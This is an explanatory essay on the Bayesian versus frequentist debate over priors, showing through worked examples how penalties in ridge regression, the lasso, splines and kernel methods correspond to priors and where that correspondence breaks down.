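# Priors, hyperparameters and regularisers, and the frequentist case against priors

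## Two schools of statistics and the word "hyperparameter"

Statistical inference is the practice of drawing conclusions about unknown quantities from data that contain chance error. Its two main schools are Bayesian and frequentist. Bayesians start with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown quantity that they fix before using the data, and then use the data to revise it. Frequentists use no prior and judge a method by how often, or how closely, it gets the right answer over many data sets. They have long objected that priors are subjective, since two analysts with different priors can reach different conclusions from the same measurements. Bayesians reply that frequentist methods also have settings that somebody must choose, such as how heavily to penalise an extreme estimate. If those settings are effectively priors, the objection seems to apply to frequentist methods too.

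### Four weighings

Suppose a metal weight is stamped "100 grams", and a laboratory wants to know the difference, θ (theta), between its true mass and 100 grams. The laboratory weighs it four times on a balance whose errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 milligrams. The readings exceed 100 grams by 1, 4, 2 and 5 milligrams, an average of 3 milligrams.

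Here θ is a parameter, an unknown quantity in a model that the analyst uses the data to estimate. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data (strictly, for continuous readings, the probability density), viewed as a function of the parameter. In this case it is proportional to

exp( −[(1 − θ)² + (4 − θ)² + (2 − θ)² + (5 − θ)²] / 8 ),

where 8 is twice the squared standard deviation. The sum in square brackets is 10 at θ = 3 and 46 at θ = 0. The readings are therefore e^4.5, or about 90, times as probable if the object is 3 milligrams over as they are if the stamp is exact.

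An estimator is any rule that turns data into a guess at the parameter. The average is one estimator, and four-fifths of the average is another. A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, describes frequentism as taking such an algorithm and studying its properties. To do that, the frequentist imagines the laboratory repeating its four weighings endlessly on the same object. Bias is the difference between the estimator's average value over those repetitions and the true θ. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter across repetitions. Risk is the average loss at one fixed true value. When the loss is squared error, risk equals the squared bias plus the variance.

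The average has no bias and a variance of 1 (a single reading's variance of 4, divided by four readings), so its risk is 1 for every θ. Four-fifths of the average has a variance of 0.64 and a bias of −0.2θ, so its risk is 0.64 + 0.04θ². This is lower than the plain average's risk when θ is within 3 milligrams of zero. At θ = 6 it is 2.08, more than twice the plain average's risk.

The more parameters a model has, the more closely it can fit the noise in its data. Suppose the laboratory suspects that its balance drifts, and fits a cubic curve to the four readings in the order it took them. A cubic has four coefficients, so the curve passes through all four points exactly. But it predicts 23 milligrams for the fifth weighing, where the average predicts 3. This is overfitting, in which a model reproduces the noise in its own data and so predicts new data badly. Penalties on extreme estimates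 are one of the main defences against it.

### What each school means by probability

For a frequentist, a probability is the share of trials that end in a given outcome over a long run of a repeatable process. When an object is weighed repeatedly, the readings have probabilities but the object's mass does not, because it is unknown but stays the same from one weighing to the next. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability*, gave the example of the thousandth decimal of π. He did not know the digit, but it was not a random variable, since its value does not depend on the result of any experiment. He treated the average income of Londoners in 1935 in the same way. The probability that it lay between £100 and £300 was either zero or one, and the only way to learn which was to find out the income.

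Bayesians use probability to describe uncertainty, even about things that don't repeat. *Bayesian and Frequentist Estimation and Inference* adopts the statistician I. J. Good's definition of a Bayesian as someone who thinks it makes sense to talk about the probability that a hypothesis is true, given the evidence. Many Bayesians read such a probability as a degree of belief, but not all do. In *Against overly restrictive definitions*, Gelman objects that the probabilities in his Bayesian work are no more subjective than the normal distributions and logistic regressions common in frequentist textbooks.

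The two schools disagree on ordinary questions, such as how probable it is that a doctor's patient will relapse within a year. Matloff (2025), in *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, would have the doctor give the percentage of similar patients who relapse. Arman Oganisian, who had posed the case, called this a valid frequentist answer to a different question. He said the doctor had asked about one particular patient, but Matloff could not see the difference.

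A view about what probability means does not determine which method to use. *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown* points out that two people who both treat their expectations as probabilities can still disagree about whether a Bayesian or a frequentist technique suits a given problem.

### Bayes' rule

Once a parameter may have a probability distribution, Bayes' rule gives the effect of the data x on it:

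p(θ | x) = p(x | θ) p(θ) / p(x).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood and the second is the prior. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior's total probability equal one. The left side is the posterior, the distribution over the parameter given the data.

Suppose the laboratory's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, because manufacturers aim for the stamp and rarely miss by much. The prior density at θ = 3 is about a third of the density at θ = 0. The likelihood favours 3 over 0 by 90 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 29 to 1 in favour of 3.

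The same multiplication at every value of θ yields another normal distribution. Its mean, as Lindley and Smith (1972), in *Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model*, explain for the general case, is a weighted average of the ordinary estimate and the prior mean, with weights inversely proportional to their variances. The average reading has variance 1 and the prior has variance 4, so the weights are 1 and ¼:

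(1 × 3 + ¼ × 0) / (1 + ¼) = 2.4.

The posterior variance is 1 / (1 + ¼) = 0.8. Statisticians call the pull from 3 towards 0 shrinkage. 2.4 is four-fifths of the average, so the odd-looking estimator is what a Bayesian with this prior would report.

Frequentists accept Bayes' rule, which is a theorem about conditional probability. *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference*, another LessWrong post, gives the standard medical example. If 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of them and negative for 80% of people without it, then someone who tests positive has about a 4.3% chance of having the disease. The calculation needs only known frequencies. Neyman called the Bayesian solution "theoretically perfect" when the parameter is a random variable with a known distribution, but he thought such cases quite exceptional. Parameters are generally unknown constants, for which a prior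 has no meaning in his theory, and even when a parameter varies at random, the statistician usually does not know its distribution. If the metal weight had come at random from a production line with years of records, he could have used a prior based on those records, but he rejected priors that the analyst chooses by intuition.

Neyman did not call the rival theory false, though. He wrote in a footnote that the theoretical choice between equally legitimate systems was "a matter of personal taste". Harold Jeffreys, whose own theory of probability permitted such priors, communicated Neyman's paper to the Royal Society.

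### Two kinds of 95% interval

Both schools report a range as well as a single number. A 95% confidence interval comes from a rule whose intervals contain the true θ in 95% of repeated data sets, whatever the value of θ. That percentage is the rule's coverage. For the weighings, the rule is to take the average plus or minus 1.96 times its standard deviation of 1, which gives 1.04 to 4.96.

The 95% describes the rule for computing intervals rather than any single interval. Neyman considered a sample that had already produced limits of 1 and 2, and said that the stated probability obviously did not apply to the true value lying between them, because the parameter is a constant and is either in the interval or outside it. He offered a long-run success rate instead. A statistician who works through a thousand different problems with 99% intervals, each from its own experiment, will be right in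 about 99% of them.

A 95% credible interval is a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability. With the laboratory's prior, it runs from 0.65 to 4.15, centred on 2.4. The Bayesian can say what Neyman ruled out, that θ lies in this range with probability 95%, given these readings and this prior. The statement depends on the prior. If the laboratory kept its prior and weighed many objects that were really 6 milligrams over, only about three-quarters of its credible intervals would contain 6. For objects that matched the stamp exactly, about 97% of the intervals would contain the true value. Over objects whose errors followed the prior, the average would be 95%.

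As the prior grows wider, the credible interval approaches 1.04 to 4.96, the same numbers as the confidence interval but with a different meaning. When the prior is strong and the data are few, the two intervals can lead to opposite conclusions. *Bayes’ rule =/= Bayesian inference* describes someone who claims that an ordinary-looking coin lands heads 90% of the time, and who gets four heads in five flips. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of heads is 0.38 to 0.99, which is consistent with the claim. An analyst whose prior is equivalent to roughly sixty earlier flips, half of them heads, gets a credible interval of 0.40 to 0.64 and rejects the claim.

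### Two meanings of "hyperparameter"

The laboratory's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Bayesians call these two numbers hyperparameters because they are parameters of the prior, not of the model for the readings. Lindley and Smith were using the word this way by 1972. In their opening example, the parameters are the unknown yields of several crop varieties, and the hyperparameter is the common mean around which those yields scatter. They believed they had borrowed the term from Good but could not find where he had used it.

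Machine learning practitioners use the word far more loosely. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) distinguishes parameters, which the fitting procedure produces, from hyperparameters, which are supplied to it beforehand. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, applies the word to anything we can control to affect learning. This includes the learning rate, which controls how large a step a training algorithm takes each time it adjusts the parameters. It would also include the number of trees in a model built from decision trees.

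A learning rate does not appear to be a parameter of any probability distribution. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) comes closest to connecting the two usages. It describes hyperparameters as shaping a method's inductive bias, the set of assumptions the method relies on to generalise beyond its training data. A prior is one such assumption, but this does not imply that every such assumption is a prior.

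### The argument

The case against the frequentist objection runs as follows.

1. Frequentist methods need hyperparameters.
2. Each hyperparameter corresponds to a prior.
3. So frequentists use priors without naming them.
4. So their objection to priors fails.

The word "hyperparameter" must keep one meaning throughout the argument. If it means a parameter of a prior, premise 2 is true by definition and premise 1 assumes the conclusion. If it means any setting that the analyst does not fit along with the model, premise 1 becomes plausible and premise 2 needs proof.

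Even then, premise 1 is a little too strong. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes that simple models such as linear regression have no hyperparameters. The plain average of four readings has none either. The premise holds for methods with penalties or other tuning settings, which cover much of modern practice.

The dispute rests on premise 2 and on the step from 3 to 4. Penalties give premise 2 its clearest support. *Generative Bayesian Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) treats the duality between penalising a fit and finding the highest point of a posterior as a central link. A commenter on *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* goes further, citing theorems by the statistician Abraham Wald to argue that any statistically good frequentist procedure must have a corresponding prior. *Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* is more guarded and finds a Bayesian interpretation for many common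 procedures rather than all. The 95% in a confidence interval is an awkward case for the premise, because an analyst chooses it by hand and it changes the reported range, yet Bayesians have to choose the same number in addition to their prior.

Whether the step from 3 to 4 works depends largely on what the objection was. Matloff complains that data can check a frequentist's assumptions but not feelings. A frequentist who reports 2.4 for the metal weight has done the same arithmetic as the Bayesian, but need not believe that θ came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The frequentist can defend the estimate by its risk, 0.64 + 0.04θ², which holds at every θ without any prior and shows where the estimator does badly. A Bayesian will ask why the frequentist chose four-fifths rather than nine-tenths, if not from some view about where θ is likely to lie. A frequentist who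 concedes this might still conclude that a hidden prior is a defect in the method and does not justify using an open one.

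## How a penalty turns into a prior

The laboratory's estimate of 2.4 milligrams came from a normal prior centred on zero, but an analyst with no prior can reach the same number. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a model, picks the θ with the smallest sum of squared errors. For the four weighings that is the average, 3. Suppose the analyst adds θ² to the sum, so that large values of θ cost more, and minimises

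(1 − θ)² + (4 − θ)² + (2 − θ)² + (5 − θ)² + θ².

The minimum is at 12/5 = 2.4. The extra term is a penalty, also called a regulariser. It has the same effect as the prior because of Bayes' rule.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalised fit

Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by the prior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives

−log p(θ | x) = −log p(x | θ) − log p(θ) + log p(x).

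The last term does not involve θ, so the posterior mode, the value of θ with the highest posterior density, minimises the sum of the first two terms on the right. The first term is large when θ fits the data badly, and the second, which acts as the penalty, is large when the prior density at θ is low.

Perry and Mahoney (2011), in *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation*, go through these steps for regression with normally distributed errors. If the errors have variance s², the first term is the sum of squared errors divided by 2s², plus a constant. Multiplying everything by 2s² leaves the minimum where it was, and the quantity to minimise becomes

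sum of squared errors + 2s² × (−log p(θ)).

Any prior density gives a penalty in this way. Conversely, a penalty P(θ) gives a density proportional to exp(−P(θ)/2s²), where s² is the noise variance. This is a proper prior only if the total area under the curve is finite. Because the formula includes s², a penalty determines a prior only once the analyst also specifies how noisy the data are.

Normal errors simplify the algebra, but the correspondence does not require them. *Convergence analysis of data augmentation algorithms in Bayesian lasso models* (2025) states it for a general likelihood, with different kinds of prior on two groups of coefficients. The posterior mode minimises a loss plus a penalty on each group that corresponds to that group's prior.

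### Ridge regression and the normal prior

Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty of λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared coefficients. To find its prior, start with a normal distribution that has mean 0 and variance t². Its negative logarithm is θ²/2t² plus a constant, and multiplying by 2s² gives (s²/t²)θ². The penalty strength is therefore

λ = s²/t²,

the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Noisy data or a narrow prior make the penalty heavy.

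When θ is a single quantity measured n times, setting the derivative to zero gives an estimate equal to the sum of the measurements divided by n + λ. If the noise variance is 4 and the prior variance is 1, then λ = 4. Sixteen measurements averaging 5 add up to 80, so the estimate is 80/20 = 4. A single measurement of 5 gives 5/5 = 1. The penalty is the same in both cases, but it shrinks the estimate less when there are more data. For the metal weight, both variances were 4, so λ was 1.

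The posterior here is also normal, so its mean and mode are the same, and the ridge estimate is both. The textbook chapter *Regularization* notes this about ridge, but the mean and mode can differ under other penalties.

Ridge regression was designed for problems where predictors nearly duplicate each other. Least squares can hardly separate the effects of two such predictors, so tiny changes in the data can change the coefficients greatly. *Bayesian Regularization* (Polson and Sokolov, 2019) gives an example with two observations. Both predictors equal 1 in the first observation, and they equal 1 and 1.1 in the second. If the responses are 2 and 2, least squares gives coefficients of 2 and 0. If the second response rises to 2.1, the coefficients become 1 and 1. Ridge with λ = 0.1 gives 0.95 and 0.95 in the first case and 0.95 and 1.00 in the second. The corresponding prior is weak, with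 a variance ten times that of the noise. It has little effect on the sum of the two coefficients, which the data determine well, but a large effect on their difference, which the data hardly determine at all.

### Imaginary measurements

The estimate of 80/20 is also the average the analyst would get by adding four measurements of exactly zero to the sixteen real ones. The average of four measurements, each with a variance of 4, has a variance of 1, the same as the prior's. So λ is the number of imaginary measurements, though it need not be a whole number.

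The same trick works in regression. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes adding one fake observation for each coefficient. Each fake observation has a response of zero, a value of √λ for that coefficient's predictor, and a value of zero for every other predictor. Its squared error is λ times the squared coefficient, so running ordinary least squares on the enlarged data set gives the ridge estimate.

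Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Synthetic Priors*, trace the idea to I. J. Good, who proposed in 1950 that any prior should be interpretable as the posterior from a hypothetical past experiment. They show that this interpretation is exact for a broad family of models when the prior has the matching mathematical form. For example, the coin analyst's prior was worth about sixty flips, half of them heads, so after four heads in five real flips the posterior mean is 34/65, or 0.52.

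Expressing a prior as imaginary data also shows how much it affects the results. Polson and Sokolov simulated a drug trial with 300 patients and added 20 imaginary ones, ten on placebo with one response and ten on the top dose with three. The imaginary patients moved the estimated response rates by at most 0.3 percentage points and narrowed the 95% credible intervals by 3 to 6%. A critic may find it hard to judge whether λ = 4 is reasonable, but can easily ask what justifies adding four measurements that nobody made, whether λ belongs to a prior or a ridge penalty.

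### Other centres, and no penalty at all

A penalty of λ(θ − m)² pulls the estimate towards m instead of zero, and m is then the mean of the prior. With m = 3 and λ = 4, the sixteen measurements averaging 5 give an estimate of (80 + 12)/20 = 4.6, as if the four imaginary measurements had all been 3. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) uses this kind of penalty to carry knowledge from one data set to the next, and points out that it corresponds to a normal prior on the coefficients. In the "catalytic" priors that Polson and Sokolov review, the centre comes from fitting a simpler model to the same data.

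Ordinary ridge has a centre too, and choosing zero is not always harmless. If sixteen thermometer readings of a room average 20°C, ridge with λ = 4 gives 16°C. If the readings are first converted to Fahrenheit, they average 68°F and ridge gives 54.4°F, or about 12.4°C. The penalty strength is the same, but 0°F is much colder than 0°C. Zero makes more sense for the metal weight, because the manufacturer was aiming for it, and for the coefficient of a variable that may well have no effect.

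Setting λ = 0 removes the penalty. The matching prior has the same density everywhere and is the limit of normal priors as their variance grows without bound. *Variational Garrote for Sparse Inverse Problems* (Lee, Soh and Jo, 2026) describes a fit without regularisation as having a flat implicit prior. On this reading, even the plain average of the four weighings has a prior. But a flat density over an infinite line has an infinite total, so it is not a probability distribution. A frequentist who reports the plain average can therefore fairly deny having used a prior in the strict sense.

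### The lasso and the Laplace prior

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares. The corresponding prior is the Laplace, or double-exponential, distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−|θ|/b). The density has a sharp peak at zero and falls exponentially on both sides.

Take one measurement x with a noise variance of 1, and a Laplace prior with b = 1. The negative log posterior, apart from constants, is

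½(x − θ)² + |θ|,

which is the lasso with λ = 1. (If the squared error is not halved, the same prior gives λ = 2. Software differs on this, so a reported λ cannot be turned into a prior without checking the formula.) For positive θ the derivative is θ − x + 1, which is zero at θ = x − 1. A measurement of 3 therefore becomes 2. For a measurement of 0.5 the same formula would give −0.5, which is not positive, and no negative θ does better. Moving θ up from zero raises the penalty by 1 per unit and lowers the error term by at most 0.5 per unit, so the best choice is exactly 0.

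This Laplace prior has a variance of 2. A normal prior with the same variance multiplies every measurement by two-thirds.

| Measurement | Flat prior (no penalty) | Laplace prior (lasso) | Normal prior (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

In the table, the two penalties give the same estimate only at 3. The lasso subtracts a fixed amount and stops at zero, while ridge shrinks every value by the same proportion. The prior densities explain the difference. The lasso's Laplace density is nearly twice ridge's normal density at zero and about 36 times as high at 6, so it strongly favours small values without making large ones very improbable. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, gave this explanation for the lasso's tendency to produce estimates that are either large or zero.

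Tibshirani's simulations suggest that the choice between these shapes matters in practice. In one, all eight true coefficients were 0.85, and ridge had a median squared error of 2.30, against 4.87 to 5.85 for the lasso and 6.50 for least squares. In another, one coefficient was 5 and the other seven were zero, and the lasso's error was 0.89 to 1.26, against 2.89 for least squares and 3.53 for ridge. Ridge and the lasso each did well when the true coefficients looked like draws from the method's own implicit prior, so a user choosing between them has to guess which kind of coefficients to expect.

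But a Laplace prior gives zero probability to a coefficient being exactly zero. The lasso produces exact zeros because its estimate is the posterior mode. An analyst who thinks that many coefficients are exactly zero can use a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts some probability on zero and spreads the rest over a normal distribution. In the version that Polson and Sokolov derive in *Bayesian Regularization*, the negative log posterior contains a ridge term and a fixed penalty for every non-zero coefficient. This fixed penalty is log 9, or about 2.2, if the prior probability that a coefficient is non-zero is 10%, and it falls to zero if that probability is 50%.

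### Curves and functions

Penalties can also act on the shape of a curve. Suppose readings at three equally spaced times are 0, 3 and 0, and the analyst wants smoothed values f₁, f₂ and f₃. The expression f₁ − 2f₂ + f₃ measures how sharply the sequence bends, and is zero when the three points lie on a straight line. Minimising the squared errors plus λ times the squared bend, with λ = 1/6, gives 0.5, 2 and 0.5. These values are halfway between the readings and the best-fitting straight line, which is 1, 1 and 1.

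The rule for ridge gives the bend a normal prior with mean zero and variance 6s². The penalty doesn't depend on the line's height or slope, so the prior on those is flat. The noise in three readings also gives their bend a variance of 6s². The data and the prior are therefore equally informative about the bend, so the estimate of the bend is halved from −6 to −3.

A smoothing spline does the same for a whole curve. It minimises the squared errors plus λ times the total squared curvature, and George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba showed in 1970 that this curve is also a Bayesian estimate under a suitable prior on curves. Other statisticians reached similar results from different models. Weinert and Kailath (1974), in *Stochastic Interpretations and Recursive Algorithms for Spline Functions*, used a probabilistic interpretation of splines to build algorithms that process one data point at a time,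 which helps when measurements arrive in real time. *On the equivalence of two stochastic approaches to spline smoothing* later linked two of the models in which the spline is the expected value of a random process, given noisy observations of it. The correspondence also gave these researchers faster ways to compute the curve.

Kernel methods extend the idea to functions of almost any input. A kernel scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel ridge regression finds a function that fits the data and has a small norm, a measure of size that the kernel defines. The norm is large for functions that change sharply between inputs the kernel scores as similar. The Bayesian counterpart is a Gaussian process, a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, with covariances given by the kernel.

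Suppose the kernel scores two neighbouring inputs, A and B, at 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other. The analyst observes a value of 2 at A, with a noise variance of 1. The Gaussian process posterior mean is 1 at A, because the prior and noise have equal variances, and 0.5 at B. Kernel ridge regression with λ = 1 gives the same two numbers. *Gaussian Processes and Kernel Methods* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2018) states the general result that the kernel ridge estimate is identical to the posterior mean. It adds that two essentially separate communities had developed the methods almost independently. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) covers further equivalences, including in numerical integration and in measuring the distance between two distributions.

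The exact match with the posterior mean relies on squared error. In *The connection between Bayesian estimation of a Gaussian random field and RKHS*, Aravkin, Bell and colleagues (2013) considered other measures of misfit, such as absolute error, which outliers affect less. They showed that, with these measures, the kernel estimate gives the posterior mode at any finite set of inputs. The result is restricted to finite sets because a distribution over whole functions generally has no ordinary density whose peak would define the mode.

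### Who proposed the Bayesian reading

Penalties were used before statisticians adopted them. Polson and Sokolov's history begins with the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who published on the subject in 1943 and set out general methods in 1963. He worked on ill-posed problems, in which a slight change in the data can greatly alter the solution. His penalty could already be centred on a value other than zero. Most of the early Soviet work went into proving that the penalised solutions converged to the right answer, which can be done without a prior.

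Arthur Hoerl suggested the ridge estimate in 1962. The main paper, Hoerl and Kennard's *Ridge Regression* (1970), argued for it on frequentist grounds and proved that some positive penalty always gives a lower average squared error than least squares. It also gave the Bayesian reading, with a normal prior of mean zero and variance s²/λ. For readers who "do not like the philosophical implications" of treating the coefficients as random, it offered constrained estimation as an alternative. One version finds the best fit whose coefficients lie within a fixed distance of zero.

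On any one data set, the constraint gives the same answer as the penalty if the analyst picks the matching limit, but the matching limit changes with the data. With sixteen measurements averaging 5, a limit of 4 and a penalty with λ = 4 both give an estimate of 4. With a single measurement of 5, the same limit still gives 4, but the same penalty gives 1. An analyst who keeps λ fixed as the data accumulate behaves like someone with a fixed normal prior, but one who keeps the limit fixed does not.

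Hoerl and Kennard also showed that, when the predictors are uncorrelated, the ideal penalty for each coefficient is the noise variance divided by the square of the true coefficient. The Bayesian formula, s²/t², has the same form but replaces the true square with the average squared coefficient under the prior. The frequentist version depends on the coefficient the analyst is trying to find, so the analyst has to use an estimate or a guess instead. Hoerl and Kennard accepted that using a biased estimator such as ridge "implies some prior bound" on the coefficients, but they thought the data could help show which values were reasonable.

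Their DuPont colleague Donald Marquardt went further. His own 1970 paper on ridge gave it a Bayesian interpretation based on fictitious data points. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* in 1982, he concluded that "all good data modeling must involve the explicit imposition of prior information". He allowed that this information could enter through the design of the experiment instead of the analysis, since a good design can make plain least squares adequate.

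The lasso has a similar history. Researchers had used absolute-value penalties since the 1970s, and by 1995 Williams had put Laplace priors on the parameters of neural networks. Tibshirani's 1996 paper introduced the name "lasso" and, in a short section, derived the estimate as a posterior mode. Park and Casella (2008) later computed the whole posterior under the Laplace prior, which gave them credible intervals as well as estimates.

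The papers that established ridge and the lasso named the corresponding priors, so frequentists did not leave the priors unnamed for these two methods. Hoerl and Kennard did not think a reader had to believe in the prior to use the estimate.

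## Why a penalty and a prior are not the same thing

Hoerl and Kennard offered ridge regression even to readers who did not believe in the corresponding prior. Whether those readers still use a prior depends on how much of the posterior the estimate reflects. The lasso turned a measurement of 0.5 into an estimate of exactly 0, which is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior with b = 1. But under the same posterior, θ has a 63% probability of being positive and a mean of 0.24.

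In Bayesian theory, the best single number to report depends on how bad different errors are, so the mode is not always the best choice. The posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error. The mode is best when all errors beyond some tiny margin are equally bad.

### The peak and the rest of the posterior

The statistician Dan Simpson argued in 2017 that a penalty is not a prior, because a penalty concerns only what the maximum looks like, whereas a prior concerns where the parameter could plausibly be. The lasso finds the best-fitting coefficients whose absolute values add up to less than some limit. The corresponding Laplace prior, with scale b = 1, gives each coefficient a 5% chance of being more than 3 from zero and a 5% chance of being within 0.05 of zero. Someone who holds this prior for 100 coefficients therefore expects about five large ones and about five negligible ones, but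 many people who use the lasso expect a few large coefficients and dozens of negligible ones.

Simpson added that a prior lets an analyst simulate data before collecting any, by drawing parameter values from the prior and then data from the model. Scientists in the field can then judge whether the simulated data are realistic. One commenter replied that penalised methods can also make predictions in advance. The commenter's own method penalised the distance of each coefficient from a prior guess, and those guesses already yield predictions. Simpson asked where the parameters for a full predictive distribution would come from, and the commenter agreed that the method supplied only average predictions.

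Another commenter pointed out that Bayesians sometimes choose a different prior when they plan to report the posterior mode. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much test scores vary between schools but has data from only a few. The likelihood can peak at a variance of zero even if the schools probably differ a little, and under many priors the posterior mode will then be zero too. A prior whose density falls to zero at zero variance moves the mode away from zero. An analyst who reports the posterior mean doesn't need such a prior, because an average over positive values is positive. Simpson answered that a "prior" that changes with the estimation method isn't a prior, and that he would rather call the whole procedure penalised maximum likelihood. This seems right if a prior is meant to express what the analyst already knew about the parameter, since that knowledge doesn't depend on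 which summary the analyst reports later.

The commenters also disagreed about what to conclude when a penalty matches a silly prior. One thought you need a very good reason to ignore the silliness. Simpson thought penalties could be much simpler than priors, because a prior also has to keep the parameter within a plausible range. A third view was that each penalised estimate corresponds to a class of priors, so finding a silly one among them is only a weak criticism.

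### One estimate, several priors

A small example supports the third view. Suppose a statistician observes k successes in n independent trials and estimates the chance of success, p, as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes in three trials, the estimate is 0.8, which is less extreme than the raw success rate of 1.

A Bayesian can get this formula from two different priors. Under a uniform prior, the posterior density is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k), and its mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Under a Beta(2,2) prior, whose density is proportional to p(1 − p), the posterior density is proportional to p^(k+1) (1 − p)^(n−k+1), and its mode is (k + 1)/(n + 2).

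The uniform prior gives a 10% probability to p being below 0.1, and Beta(2,2) gives less than 3%. The probabilities still differ after the three successes, when p has a 19% chance of exceeding 0.95 under the uniform prior and a 3% chance under Beta(2,2). But the two routes lead to the same estimate for every k and n, so nobody could tell from the estimates which prior the statistician had used, or whether there was one at all.

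### A change of scale

The uniform prior can also produce 0.8 as a mode, if the statistician works with the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as logistic regression does. After three successes in three trials, the posterior density on the probability scale is proportional to p³, which is highest at p = 1. Converting it to a density on the log-odds scale means multiplying by p(1 − p), because a given step in log-odds covers a smaller range of p near 0 and 1 than in the middle. The result is proportional to p⁴(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.8. The change of scale moves the mode but leaves the prior, the data and all the posterior probabilities the same. For example, the probability that p exceeds one half is 15/16 on either scale.

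A penalty does not depend on the scale used to describe the parameter. The penalty at p = 0.9 is the same if the statistician describes that chance as log-odds of 2.2. The penalised estimate is therefore the same on every scale, as is the unpenalised estimate, which here is p = 1. A prior density is probability per unit, so it changes when a new scale stretches the units unevenly. A penalty can therefore equal the negative log-prior on one scale and differ from it on another, so anyone who claims that a penalty corresponds to a prior has to specify the scale.

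The posterior mean also depends on the scale. The average log-odds in this example is 11/6, which converts to a probability of 0.86. But a statistician who averages log-odds has chosen to minimise squared error in log-odds instead of in p, and can defend that choice as a judgement about which errors matter. The change of mode has no comparable justification. The issue arises for probabilities, variances and other quantities that analysts often transform, but rarely for ordinary regression coefficients, because switching from kilograms to grams multiplies the density by a constant and leaves the peak at the equivalent value.

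### Penalties that produce posterior means

The two routes to (k + 1)/(n + 2) have a general counterpart for measurements with normal errors. Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, studied denoising, the recovery of a signal from a copy with normal noise added. He proved that the posterior mean under any prior also minimises the squared error plus some penalty. The posterior mean is therefore also the posterior mode under a second prior, proportional to exp(−penalty), which generally differs from the first.

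Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l₀ Regularized Least Squares*, explain how to find the penalty. They start from a result known as Tweedie's formula. If y is the observation, s² the noise variance and m(y) the marginal likelihood, then

posterior mean = y + s² × (slope of log m at y).

For the metal weight, the average reading of 3 has a noise variance of 1 and the prior has a variance of 4, so the marginal likelihood is a normal density with variance 5. The slope of its logarithm at 3 is −3/5, and the formula gives 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, as before.

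A penalised estimate z has a similar form. It minimises (y − z)²/2s² + φ(z), where φ is the penalty, and setting the derivative to zero gives

z = y − s² × (slope of φ at z).

The two estimates agree if the slope of φ at z is minus the slope of log m at y. Applying this condition at every y determines the whole penalty. The prior affects the penalty only through m, which is the prior blurred by the noise, so there is no reason to expect the penalty to equal the negative log-prior.

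With a normal prior, the posterior mean equals the ridge estimate, but a spike-and-slab prior gives a very different result. Suppose a coefficient has a 90% chance of being exactly zero and otherwise comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 9, and the noise variance is 1. For measurements of 0.5, 3 and 9, the posterior means are 0.02, 1.8 and 8.1. None of them is zero, although the prior strongly favours zero. The lasso with λ = 1 turns the same measurements into 0, 2 and 8, although its matching Laplace prior gives no probability to exact zeros. An analyst inferring the priors from these estimates would probably match each prior to the wrong set.

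Gribonval found that the reverse step, from a penalty to a prior whose posterior mean equals the penalised estimate, works only for certain penalties, and the lasso's is not one of them. When the noise is normal, a posterior mean always rises with the measurement, unless the prior puts all its probability on a single value. But the lasso estimate stays at zero for every measurement between −1 and 1. So no prior gives the lasso the lowest possible expected squared error.

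Gribonval and Machart, in *Reconciling "priors" & "priors" without prejudice?*, extended the first result to problems in which each measurement combines several unknowns. They also report that when the unknowns really do follow a Laplace distribution, penalising absolute values does worse than plain least squares if the number of measurements is less than about 15% of the number of unknowns. In that case, believing in the Laplace prior is a reason to avoid the lasso.

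### An argument among cosmologists

Cosmologists have argued over whether a penalty commits its user to a prior. They map the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but our galaxy hides part of the sky. One way to fill the gap is to describe the map as a sum of wave patterns and penalise the absolute values of their coefficients. Critics objected that this assumes a Laplace prior, whereas in the standard theory the coefficients are normally distributed. Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013), in *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, replied that the penalty involves no assumption about how any coefficient is distributed. It does require the coefficients, sorted by size, to fall off quickly, and they showed that they did in nine years of data from the WMAP satellite. Normally distributed coefficients can also fall off quickly if their variances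 are very unequal.

The frequentists' best example is compressed sensing, which can recover a signal exactly from far fewer measurements than the signal has components, provided that most of the components are zero. It does this by minimising the sum of the components' absolute values. That penalty corresponds to a Laplace prior, yet the method recovers signals that a Laplace prior would never generate.

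Starck and colleagues also rejected the idea that the estimates should look like draws from the prior. Even when the prior is correct, the estimates do not look like such draws. For example, if the true errors of many metal weights have a variance of 4 and the noise in the laboratory's averages has a variance of 1, the laboratory's shrunken estimates will have a variance of only 3.2.

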